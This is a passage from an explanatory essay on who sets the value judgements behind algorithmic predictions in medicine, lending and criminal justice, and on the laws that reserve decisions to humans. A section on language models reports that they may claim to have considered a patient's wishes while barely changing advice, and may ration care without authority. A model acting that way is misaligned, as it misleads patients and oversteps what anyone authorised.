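| D | Makes a recommendation from a fixed cut-off | Accepts or overturns it | No |
| E | Decides from a fixed cut-off | Nothing | No |
| F | Decides in a way that fits the patient's values | Nothing | Yes |

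Birch and colleagues favour pathways A and B. Pathways C and D show that adding a human doesn't solve the problem, since a clinician can ignore a patient's values as easily as a programmer can.

Their objection to F is that patients don't want it. They surveyed American patient-advocacy groups, and most respondents accepted AI only alongside a human reader. Most also worried that a clinician or an algorithm might hide uncertainty about their scan, or deal with it without considering their preferences. Advocacy groups may not speak for most patients, although a Dutch survey of the general public also found no support for AI reading mammograms alone. The objection would also weaken if people came to trust such systems.

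To learn a patient's values, Birch and colleagues suggest a questionnaire like the ones financial advisers use to measure an investor's appetite for risk. They admit that the wording could influence the answers. Yu, Healey and colleagues (2024) point out in *Medical Artificial Intelligence and Human Values* that older methods have the same weakness. In one, the standard gamble, a person chooses between living for some years in poor health and taking a gamble that brings either normal health or death. The interviewer varies the odds until the person has no preference. Someone who has no preference when the chance of normal health is 90% values life in poor health at 0.9, on a scale where death is 0 and normal health is 1.

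Asking patients to pick a cut-off directly would be riskier still. Stanford HAI's *Dialing in Patient Attitudes* (2022), an article about the proposal, suggests that a patient who dislikes treatment might have a cut-off of 90%. By the formula for weighing errors, that patient would consider a needless procedure nine times as bad as a missed disease. Few people would probably agree with that comparison, so a questionnaire should show patients what their answers imply. Patients interviewed for *A qualitative interview study investigating patient, health professional, and developer perspectives* had trouble understanding what a numerical risk meant in practice, or why a tool recommended a mental health referral above 30%.

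Some patients have no settled view about these errors or don't want to give one, and Birch and colleagues accept that these patients will need a sensible default cut-off. If most patients keep the default, whoever sets it will decide for them, which is close to what the proposal was meant to prevent. But a screening service could publish the default and the ratio of harms used to set it, and let any patient choose a different cut-off. Patients should also be able to depart from their own profile, for example if they usually accept risks but want to be cautious this time.

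### One test, two patients

Even an accurate test may not help a particular patient. In 2006 Andrew Vickers and Elena Elkin proposed a measure called net benefit, which takes account of how the patient weighs the two errors:

net benefit = true positives / n − (false positives / n) × p / (1 − p)

Here n is the number of patients and p is the patient's own cut-off. The last term converts false positives into the same unit as true positives. At a cut-off of 20% it is 0.25, so four needless biopsies cancel out one cancer found.

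Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, give an invented example about prostate cancer. Of 100 men with a raised result on a blood test, 10 have a dangerous cancer. A second test flags 4 of those 10 men and 9 of the 90 others. Suppose one patient has young children, fears missing a cancer above all, and has a cut-off of 5%. Another is older, dreads the biopsy, and has a cut-off of 20%. For 100 men who share each patient's values, the net benefit, counted in cancers found, would be:

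| Policy | Cancers found | Needless biopsies | Net benefit at 5% | Net benefit at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biopsy everyone | 10 | 90 | 5.3 | −12.5 |
| Biopsy only those the second test flags | 4 | 9 | 3.5 | 1.8 |
| Biopsy nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The younger man should skip the second test and have the biopsy. Even if the test cleared him, he would still have about a 7% chance of a dangerous cancer, which is above his cut-off, so no result would change his decision. The older man should take the test, because a flag would raise his chance to about 31% and a clear result would bring it well below 20%. A hospital couldn't give this advice from the test's accuracy alone.

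Net benefit doesn't determine what either man's cut-off should be. Vickers and colleagues want researchers to agree on a reasonable range first, then check whether a test does best throughout that range. They consider it unreasonable to demand more than a 20% risk before accepting a prostate biopsy. But *Development and external multicenter validation of a multimodal nomogram*, a November 2026 study, compares cut-offs of 20%, 25% and 30% for a model based on scans and blood tests. At 25%, using the model avoided 44 biopsies compared with a simpler rule and missed no additional significant cancers. At 30%, it avoided 65 biopsies but missed six more significant cancers.

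Raising the biopsy threshold from 25% to 30% therefore spared about 15 men a needless biopsy but missed six more cancers. A man with little time left might reasonably accept that trade, so a range of thresholds that stops at 20% excludes some patients' values.

### Guessing what a patient would want

An unconscious patient cannot answer questions about their treatment. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) describes S, a 26-year-old woman whose heart stopped and whose brain went without oxygen. Six months later she is in a persistent vegetative state and depends on a feeding tube. She left no instructions, and her husband and parents disagree about what she would have wanted.

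Doctors in many countries ask relatives to decide as the patient would have decided, a standard called substituted judgment. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* separates this standard into a factual question, what the patient would have chosen, and a moral claim, that acting on that choice is right. A predictive system could help only with the factual question.

Annette Rid and David Wendler formally proposed such a system, the patient preference predictor, in 2014. It would draw on a large survey in which people gave their age, sex, religion and other characteristics, and said what treatment they would want in various situations. If most young women like S said they would refuse a feeding tube, the system would predict that S would probably refuse one too.

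Critics objected that facts about other people don't show what S valued. Earp and colleagues therefore suggested a personalised version, a language model further trained on the patient's own emails, medical records, past treatment decisions or answers to questionnaires. It might predict that S, unlike most women of her age, would want to continue. Ideally, the patient would give permission beforehand to use this material.

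Relatives often guess wrong about what a patient would want. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* describes 16 studies in which 2,595 patients said what they would want in imaginary situations and someone close to them tried to predict the answers. In the studies collected in *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, the median agreement was 71%. Earp and colleagues say relatives do only slightly better than chance when the medical evidence doesn't favour one treatment.

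The first working machine-learning predictor did about as well as these relatives. *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) used survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland to predict who would want resuscitation if their heart stopped. The best of its three models was right 70.6% of the time, and all three, including one that used only demographic data, predicted better than the participants' own partners. But always guessing the more common answer might do nearly as well, as with the bail magistrates in Texas.

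Language models have had mixed results in predicting people's choices. Cheng's *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?* reports that GPT-4 predicted about 70% of patients' choices between treatments. In one experiment, its accuracy rose from 53% after seeing 5 of a person's earlier answers to 64% after 10, then levelled off. But in *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025), which asked people which of two patients should receive a kidney, language models hardly improved after seeing 20 of a person's choices. A simple neural network trained on the same 20 choices predicted the rest with 82% accuracy, so the choices contained enough information about the person's values, but the language models did not use it.

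Nobody can fully check a prediction about a patient who has lost capacity. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026), in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, note that the patient may die, or may recover with different views. Researchers can only test predictors on people who can still answer, ideally including some who are close to losing capacity. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* also reports that about 30% of patients change their preferences about end-of-life care in ways that are hard to predict.

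A predicted preference also needs a cut-off. Suppose a system gives a 70% chance that S would refuse the feeding tube. If ending a life she wanted to continue is four times as bad as prolonging one she didn't want, doctors should withdraw the tube only at 80% or more. The system could estimate how S would compare those two mistakes, but that estimate would be uncertain too. At some point her family and doctors have to decide how much certainty to require.

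### A correct guess is not a choice

A waiter who brings the dish you would have ordered, without asking you, has predicted your preference but hasn't let you choose. Some critics of preference predictors make a similar objection:

1. Respecting people's autonomy means letting them decide, and not only giving them what they would have picked.
2. A prediction is not the patient's decision, even if it is correct.
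3. So treating a patient according to a prediction doesn't fully respect their autonomy.

The argument is convincing for patients who can still speak. Even a hospital that could predict their answers perfectly would have to ask them, partly because people may form their preferences only while thinking about the question. The argument is weaker for S, because a relative's guess isn't her choice either. Earp and colleagues intend the predictor to advise relatives and doctors, not replace them, and when it is used that way, the argument isn't a reason to prefer the less accurate guess.

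A variant of the objection is that patients care about how others decide for them as well as about the result. One patient might want the most accurate prediction available, while another might prefer her husband's judgement even if he is often wrong. Earp and colleagues would have the system predict this preference too. But a machine's prediction that a patient would trust a machine is a weak reason to use one, and it would be better to ask people what they prefer while they are well.

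*P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* raises a practical dilemma for the personalised version. If S once wrote in an email that she would never want to live on a feeding tube, her family can read the email, and they will understand its context better than a model's summary would convey it. If she wrote nothing relevant, the model has no personal evidence to use. The dilemma overlooks the cases in between, where weak evidence is scattered across thousands of messages. Even then, the family could check a system that showed them the relevant messages much more easily than one that gave only its conclusion.

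The relatives themselves seem open to help from a predictor. *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* reports interviews with 26 people who had made such decisions, 21 of whom supported the idea. But the interviewees wanted to control how the prediction was used, and some feared that hospitals would use it to deny expensive care. The other five wouldn't use a predictor, however accurate, because they had decided based on what was best for the patient rather than what the patient would have chosen.

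Predictors may be most promising when used before a patient loses capacity. Some respondents to Earp and colleagues suggested that a predictor could draft an advance directive, a document that sets out a person's wishes about future treatment. The person would then correct and sign the draft, so the decision would be their own. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* similarly favours digital tools that help people choose over tools that infer what they want.

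### The values that language models bring

When a doctor or patient asks a language model what to do, the answer may reflect priorities that neither of them chose. Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) tried to measure these priorities in *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, using 50 clinical dilemmas, such as whether to hold a psychiatric patient in hospital against their will. Doctors reviewed each case to make sure both options were medically plausible. Twelve models answered every case ten times, and 25 doctors in the United States answered once.

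The researchers labelled each option by whether it promoted (+1), violated (−1) or didn't affect (0) four values: autonomy, the patient's best interests, avoiding harm, and justice. They then fitted this equation for each model and for the doctors:

log-odds of choosing the first option = w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + w₃d₃ + w₄d₄

For each value, d is the first option's label for that value minus the second option's. Each weight w shows how strongly the choices follow that value. The researchers converted these weights into shares that add up to 100%.

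Autonomy's share was 43.7% for the doctors as a group, but between 6.1% and 12.8% for GPT-5.2, Grok 4, Kimi K2 and Perplexity's Sonar Pro. The other eight models were within the range of disagreement among the doctors. The exact shares depend heavily on how the options are labelled. When other doctors relabelled them, the same models remained closest to and furthest from the doctors, but only 2 of the 12 models kept the same ranking of all four values. The 25 doctors came mainly from academic hospitals, so matching them doesn't prove that a model has good values.

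The models' consistency matters at least as much as their average priorities. In 24 of the 50 cases, no more than 70% of the doctors chose the same option, whereas a typical model gave the same answer at least 90% of the time in 82% of cases. A patient whose doctor has unusual priorities can get a second opinion, but asking the same model again will usually produce the same advice. The models differed from each other about as much as the doctors did, but that does little to help a patient whose hospital has only one model.

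Patients can tell a model what they care about, but this may change its recommendation less than they expect. In *The Value Sensitivity Gap*, Basu (2026) gave four models two cases, one about cancer and one about chest discomfort. Some versions of each case stated the patient's wishes, such as putting quality of life before length of life, and others did not. The models rated how aggressive their recommended treatment was from 1 to 5. They acknowledged the patient's stated values every time, but their ratings moved by an average of only 0.5 to 1.1 points. When no wishes were stated, GPT-5.2 averaged 3.5, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3 Pro averaged 2.

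A small shift in the advice isn't always a fault, since one treatment may be best for almost anyone. It is more worrying that Gemini 3 Pro's advice moved in the direction the patient's wishes implied only 62.5% of the time, compared with 100% for DeepSeek-R1. Instructing GPT-5.2 to list the patient's values before answering made its advice slightly less responsive to them. This is only a pilot, with two cases and ratings that the models gave themselves, but it suggests that a doctor shouldn't take "I have considered your wishes" as evidence that the advice changed.

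### Labels for hidden values

One response is to disclose a model's priorities before anyone relies on it. *The Missing Dimension in Clinical AI*, from a group led by Isaac Kohane, proposes a "Values In the Model" label that would work somewhat like the nutrition label on food, according to the University of Minnesota's announcement, *What Values Are Embedded in Healthcare AI Tools?* It would state whether a system tends towards aggressive or cautious treatment, how it weighs autonomy against preventing harm, and whether its developer tuned it to serve a business aim, such as ordering more procedures.

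Testers would fill in the label by running each system on many cases in which values conflict and comparing its choices with those of patients, doctors, insurers and others. In one case, a young woman in hospital with anorexia refuses food supplements, and doctors must decide whether to feed her by tube against her will. Of the clinicians asked, 53% put the duty to prevent harm first and 47% did not. Fourteen language models also disagreed. A label could therefore show whose choices a system resembles without declaring one answer correct.

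Basu's results suggest that one overall rating would mislead. GPT-5.2's default was 4 out of 5 for the heart case and 3 for the cancer case, so a label might need a separate entry for each field of medicine. The label should also report how much the advice changes when a patient states a preference, because a cautious default matters less if the patient can change it. Updates can alter a model's behaviour, so testers would have to repeat the tests. A label gives patients little power if they can't choose another system or ask for a doctor's own recommendation.

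### When the patient's choice gives way

The case for individual choice is weaker when other people bear some of the harm. Suppose that isolating someone who turns out not to have an infectious disease does them 1 unit of harm, and failing to isolate someone who has it does them 4 units. Considering only their own harm, a patient would choose isolation if their risk of having the disease were above 1 / (1 + 4), or 20%. If a missed infection also does 15 units of harm to other people, the cut-off falls to 1 / (1 + 19), or 5%. A patient with a 10% risk would then decline isolation on their own account, but a health authority would have a reason to insist. The patient's values still determine how bad isolation is for them, but the patient can't decide that harm to their neighbours doesn't count.

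Shared resources limit what patients can demand more than what they can refuse. In the prostate example, the policy that suits the cautious father takes 100 biopsies to find 10 cancers, while following the second test takes 13 biopsies to find 4 cancers. If a clinic can't do 100 biopsies, granting his preference could delay biopsies for men at higher risk, so the clinic may set a minimum risk for the biopsies it provides. It has no similar reason to force a biopsy on a man with a 31% risk who doesn't want one. Likewise, a patient can turn down a donated liver but can't decide how much their claim to it counts against other people's.

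A hospital that limits care for these reasons should say so, and shouldn't present the limit as a prediction of what the patient wants. Language models could blur this distinction without anyone intending it. *Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas* (2026) found that models answering fictional rare-disease dilemmas written by GPT-4.1 tended to put equal distribution of resources ahead of benefit to the individual patient. No patients or specialists answered the same dilemmas, so it isn't clear how far the models' answers differ from human judgement. A public committee could reasonably adopt the same priority as a rule for sharing out a budget. But a model that applied it while advising one patient about treatment would be rationing care without the patient's knowledge and without authority from anyone entitled to set the budget.

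## Which decisions does the law reserve to humans?

Several laws reserve decisions to humans, but they differ in what they reserve. Some bar machines from making important decisions alone, and others bar automation wherever an official has discretion. A few forbid a particular kind of prediction or require a judge to make the decision. Most reserve the final decision to a person, but few determine who chooses the outcome to predict or the cut-off for acting on the prediction.

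### When a credit score counts as a decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects, such as the automatic refusal of an online loan application. The three exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by EU or national law with suitable safeguards, or made with the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person must at least be able to give their view, contest the result and get a human to intervene.

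Lawyers long disagreed about whether Article 22 was a ban or only a right that people had to claim. Thouvenin, Früh and Henseler (2022), in *Article 22 GDPR on Automated Individual Decision-Making*, point out that the answer has far-reaching consequences. If it were only a right, a company could automate every refusal and respond only when someone complained. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the EU's highest court, the CJEU, treated Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if nobody invokes it.

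The case began when a lender refused a loan to a woman known as OQ. The lender had received negative information about her from SCHUFA, a private German company that estimates how likely people are to repay. OQ asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and requested that it erase some she thought was wrong. SCHUFA told her her score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also said that its customers made the actual decisions.

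SCHUFA was relying on the distinction between a prediction and a decision. The court held that the distinction didn't protect it in these circumstances, for three reasons:

1. The word "decision" in Article 22 is broad enough to include a calculated probability that someone will repay.
2. SCHUFA produces that probability by automated profiling.
3. The probability affects people significantly, because lenders draw strongly on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a bank refuses the loan in almost all cases if the score is too low.

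The court was also concerned that if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA wouldn't have to explain its logic to OQ, and the bank generally couldn't explain it because it doesn't have the information.

This seems right about how lending works, since a prediction that nobody questions has much the same effect as a decision. But the ruling doesn't reserve the value judgement to humans. Suppose SCHUFA gives an applicant an 88% chance of repaying, and the bank lends only at 90% or more, which implies that a default costs it nine times what a repaid loan earns. An employee at SCHUFA could correct a mistake in the 88%, but the bank sets the 90% threshold.

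The ruling also depends on what the customer does with the score, so the same score could count as a decision when SCHUFA sells it to one lender but not to another. The law firm TLT's *SCHUFA case CJEU rules on scope of Article 22* suggests that credit agencies would respond by asking lenders for assurances that they don't "draw strongly" on the scores. A lender might try to justify that assurance by having an employee glance at each refusal. European data-protection authorities have advised since 2018 that such a token review isn't enough, and that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the result.

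Article 22 still applies in the EU, but the UK has replaced it in its own version of the regulation. The replacement section, *Automated individual decision-making*, lets companies fully automate most significant decisions that don't use sensitive data such as health records. People can still contest those decisions and ask for a human to intervene. The European Commission has proposed loosening the EU rule to let companies automate a contract decision even if a human could have made it. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026) reported on July 1 that the package containing this proposal still had to go through the legislative process, and that disagreement had delayed a vote on it.

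### Where an official has discretion

Section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act, which took effect in 2017, lets an authority issue a decision entirely by machine only if a law permits it and the authority has neither discretion over the result nor latitude in judging whether the legal conditions apply. A computer could therefore work out a fee from a fixed table, but it couldn't decide whether an exam answer is good enough to pass or, if the law leaves the choice to the official, whether to waive a fee for someone who is struggling to pay.

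Finland adopted a similar rule in 2023. An authority may automate a decision if it has determined in advance that such cases need no individual consideration, or if an official has already considered the parts that do. For example, an official might decide whether a family's circumstances are exceptional, and a computer would then calculate the payment. The computer must follow rules that people have written in advance based on the law, so an authority can't use a system that works out its own rules from past cases. The authority must also formally decide to use the procedure before it starts using it.

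These rules come closer than Article 22 to reserving the value judgement itself for humans. When the law permits several decisions, an official usually has to judge which of them is best or fairest. A legislature that sets a fixed income limit for a benefit has already made that judgement, so a machine can apply the limit without making another. This fits the argument from accountability, which requires a person to answer for the rule but not to decide every case.

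The German rule is easy to avoid, though. To save money, a legislature can remove an official's discretion even where people's circumstances differ enough to deserve individual attention. Section 35a also applies only to fully automated decisions. It does not cover an official who clicks to confirm a risk score marked "refuse", although the official may have exercised no discretion.

### Predictions that police and courts may not use

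The EU's AI Act became law in 2024. Since February 2025, Article 5 of the Act has prohibited AI systems that assess the risk of a person committing a crime based solely on profiling or on personality traits. Police may still use AI to support a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime, if that assessment already rests on objective, verifiable facts linked to the crime. The Act's preamble connects the ban to the presumption of innocence.

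The word "solely" makes the ban narrow. A tool that also uses evidence about an actual offence is probably allowed, and the Act treats such tools as "high-risk" systems with extra duties. It is less clear how the ban would apply to a score built from age and past convictions, like the American pretrial scores. A points system that staff add up on paper may not count as AI, even if it makes the same predictions.

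India may go much further. The Supreme Court of India's *Regulations for Use of Artificial Intelligence in Courts, 2026* (2026), published as a draft in June, would bar courts from using AI to score anyone's risk for any purpose. The draft lists the risk of fleeing, the risk of reoffending, eligibility for bail and the credibility of witnesses. No authority could relax the ban. The rules aren't in force, and the Hindi newspaper Jagran (2026) still described them as a draft in late November. Even after adoption, the chief justice of each High Court would choose when they took effect there.

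A ban on risk scores reserves both the prediction and the value judgement to humans. A judge deciding on bail would still have to consider whether the accused might flee, using experience and the case file. The research from New York and New Jersey suggests that judges often make such forecasts badly. Nobody can check the calibration of an estimate that a judge never writes down. But a ban prevents a supplier's cut-off from becoming court policy unnoticed. It also avoids the effect that Green and Chen suspected, in which seeing a score changes how much people care about risk.

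The draft would allow an AI system to give output on sentencing questions if the court had approved that use, a human reviewed the output, and the judge treated it as advice. A language model could then recommend six years in prison, a recommendation that depends heavily on what the crime deserves, but it would not be allowed to estimate the chance that the offender will commit another crime. If the aim is to keep value judgements with the judge, it would make more sense to allow the estimate and forbid the recommendation.

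### Decisions that belong to a judge

Some rules reserve a decision to the holder of an office. The preamble to the AI Act says that AI can support judges but should not replace them, and that a human must make the final decision. A preamble helps courts interpret a law but doesn't create a duty by itself.

The Code of Virginia's *Use of artificial intelligence-based tool* (2025) requires the judge or other responsible official to make every decision on detention before trial, prosecution, sentencing, probation and parole. It prohibits making any such decision "without the involvement of a human decision-maker". Its definition of an AI-based tool covers any algorithm that analyses data and produces predictions or recommendations. People keep whatever legal objections they could already make to the use of such a tool.

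An earlier draft of that provision would have required a written explanation for accepting, modifying or rejecting the tool's output. The Virginia General Assembly's *HB 1642* (2025), the version legislators first passed, dropped that requirement but barred decisions made "solely on the basis of" a recommendation or prediction. The governor then proposed the present wording, which legislators accepted with no votes against, according to the political records site VPAP. It took effect in July 2025.

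A judge might jail everyone the tool recommends jailing and release everyone else, considering nothing but the recommendation. This would violate the law as first passed, because the recommendation would be the sole basis for each decision. The judge would seem to comply with the final version, since a human was involved in every case. A court might interpret the requirement that the judge "make" the decision as a requirement for independent judgement. But the earlier wording addressed the reasons for a decision, much as the *Loomis* ruling did in Wisconsin, while the final wording mostly addresses whether a human was involved.

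Virginia reserves far fewer decisions to humans outside the criminal courts. In March 2025 the same governor vetoed a wider bill on high-risk AI in housing, employment and health care. EPIC's *Virginia Governor Vetoes Weak AI Legislation* (2025) reports that industry and consumer groups had both opposed the bill. Industry feared it would hold back innovation, while EPIC, a privacy group, thought its exemptions would have made it almost meaningless.

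India's draft states judges' authority more strongly. AI could only assist, and judges alone would have final authority over law, fact and justice. Any official who made a decision with AI would be solely accountable for it, and couldn't excuse an obviously wrong decision on the grounds that the system was opaque or had invented facts. The official would have to take reasonable care to check the output, unless they recorded a reason for not checking it.

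This gives officials a strong motive to be careful. It could also be unfair to them, because another body would usually choose and approve the system, and they might have no way to find out how it weighs the facts.

### Green's case against relying on oversight

Ben Green, who studied risk scores with Yiling Chen, is the best-known critic of these policies. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies that require people to oversee algorithms used by governments. Some restricted decisions made by machine alone, some stressed the official's power to override the output, and some asked for oversight that was "meaningful". The argument is roughly this:

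1. These policies assume that people can notice an algorithm's mistakes and correct them.
2. The evidence suggests that people mostly can't. They follow bad advice, override good advice, and don't do much better when the system explains itself.
3. So a requirement for human oversight doesn't reliably prevent the harm that it is supposed to prevent.
4. Meanwhile, it makes flawed systems seem safe enough to adopt, and lets suppliers and agencies blame front-line staff when something goes wrong.

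Green wants institutions to carry the burden instead. Before adopting an algorithm for a decision, an agency would have to justify using one at all and provide evidence that the planned oversight works. The public would then review the agency's case, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only with democratic approval.

The second premise fits Angelova and colleagues' findings on judges who overrode a bail algorithm, but those findings mainly concern accuracy. People who are poor at correcting predictions can still be the right ones to decide what else matters. Virginia's judges seem to have made such a decision when they limited the longer sentences that risk scores implied for young offenders.

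Green could answer that the value judgement is also at risk. His experiment with Chen has more than one explanation, but given its results, lawmakers can't simply assume that a person who sees a score will weigh everything else as before.

His fourth premise has the widest consequences because it applies even to capable judges. If legislators believe that a human signature makes a tool safe, they have less reason to ask what the tool predicts or who chose the cut-off.

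### Can oversight be designed and tested?

A defender of oversight can reply that Green has shown only that most oversight is badly designed. Hospitals and courts could give reviewers more time, better information and protection from blame, then test whether their oversight works. Green's proposal is partly compatible with this reply, since it would allow oversight supported by evidence.

A county could fairly easily test whether reviewers catch mistakes. It could give them 1,000 closed cases with an error planted in 50, such as a conviction that belongs to someone else. Their oversight is useful if they catch 40 of the errors and wrongly change only 20 of the other 950 files, but the county shouldn't rely on it if they catch only 5.

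A test of value judgements needs a different design. The county could choose 200 closed cases in which the defendant had a score of 4 and show the same files and predictions to two groups of judges. The first group's policy would recommend release at a score of 4, and the second group's would recommend detention. Suppose the first group detained 30% of the defendants and the second detained 65%. The recommendation would have changed the result in at least 35% of the cases, and in those cases whoever wrote the policy would largely have made the value judgement.

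A recommendation could properly have some influence on a judge if an accountable body had chosen the policy behind it, because judges should take lawful policy seriously. That influence would be harder to defend if the recommendation came from a supplier's default setting. Albright's findings on bail recommendations suggest that the influence can be large.

### What Article 14 asks

Article 14 of the AI Act is a detailed attempt to require oversight by design. It applies to high-risk systems, which include those used for credit scoring, hiring, many public benefits and parts of policing and justice. Their providers must build them so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate, the people in charge must be able to:

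- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it isn't working properly;
- stay aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or override its output;
- interrupt it safely.

Another article requires organisations that use such a system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, so a clerk who isn't allowed to disagree with the system wouldn't be enough. Together these duties address several of Green's complaints.

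These duties do not yet apply to the systems discussed here. They were due to begin in August 2026, but the EU postponed them a few days beforehand. The rules for the Act's main list of high-risk uses will now apply from December 2, 2027, according to the Slovenian regulator AKOS in *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*. That list covers credit assessment, employment, education and law enforcement, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), attributes the delay to the late preparation of technical standards and national supervision. It also weakens organisations' duty to ensure that their staff understand AI, requiring only that they take measures to support that understanding. This will matter for oversight if organisations train people less as a result.

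Article 14 is mainly meant to prevent risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and it ensures that someone can override a result. Whatever the timetable, it doesn't require evidence that people do so when they should, and it doesn't assign the choice of cut-off to anyone. Elsewhere, the Act requires the provider to document what a system is designed to optimise and the trade-offs made in building it. This documentation is useful to a regulator who asks for it, but the provider can still make those choices.

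### Protecting the decision or protecting the rule

A law could instead require an accountable body, such as a legislature, a county council or a public agency, to set the target outcome and the cut-off. The body would have to publish both, with the error costs that the cut-off implies, and approve any later change. Existing laws go only part of the way towards this:

| Rule | Could an official comply by approving every output? | Who must choose the cut-off? |
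|---|---|---|
| Article 22 of the GDPR | Not if the approval is only a formality | Nobody in particular |
| Germany's section 35a | Yes, because it covers only full automation | For full automation, the law must leave no discretion |
| Finland's 2023 law | The limits apply only to automated decisions | For those, people must write the rules beforehand |
| Article 14 of the AI Act | Possibly, if the official could have overridden the output | Nobody in particular |
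| Virginia's 2025 statute | Probably | Nobody in particular |

The difference would be large in a county like Pennington, where jailing everyone who scored 4 or more would put over three times as many people in jail as jailing only those who scored 6. If Virginia's wording applied, the county could adopt either policy as long as a judge made each decision. A law that protected the rule would force the county to choose between the policies in public and, if it chose the stricter one, to defend the extra needless detentions.

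Legislatures already regulate parts of predictions in this way. The German law at issue in OQ's case barred the use of credit scores based only on addresses. It also limited when an unpaid debt could count against someone. A debt counted if, for example, a final court judgment had confirmed it or the person had expressly admitted it. Otherwise the creditor might have to send two written reminders, warn the person about the credit agency, and show that the person hadn't disputed the debt. These rules express value judgements about what evidence is fair to hold against a borrower, and elected politicians made them openly. The German court still doubted that the law was compatible with Article 22, because the law regulated only the use of a score, not its creation.

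If the law reserved only the choice of target and cut-off to humans, and a machine applied the cut-off to everyone, nobody could take account of a defendant's seriously ill child or anything else the rule didn't cover. A legislature could also set the cut-off too harshly, though publishing it would make the choice easier to criticise.

European law also limits how far a legislature can settle such questions in advance. When a company justifies using personal data by its legitimate interests, someone has to balance those interests against the person's rights, and the CJEU held that national law can't definitively prescribe the result. The ruling concerns data protection, not cut-offs for loans or bail, but a similar worry applies to any rule that leaves no room for individual circumstances.

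Detention and sentencing should have both protections. An accountable body would choose the outcome to predict and the cut-off, and a judge would decide each case with real power to depart from the system's result. For a routine benefit with a clear entitlement, it may be enough for an accountable body to set the rule and for people to be able to request a human review. Reviewing every payment by hand would delay help without adding a needed value judgement. American federal law, which reserves certain value judgements to government employees, would fit this approach better if it also covered the default settings in software that agencies buy.

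Such a law is harder to write for language models, which may weigh errors differently from case to case. A legislature could require a model to report only a probability, which officials would compare with the public cut-off. If the supplier can't separate the probability from the recommendation, the accountable body has no rule to approve.
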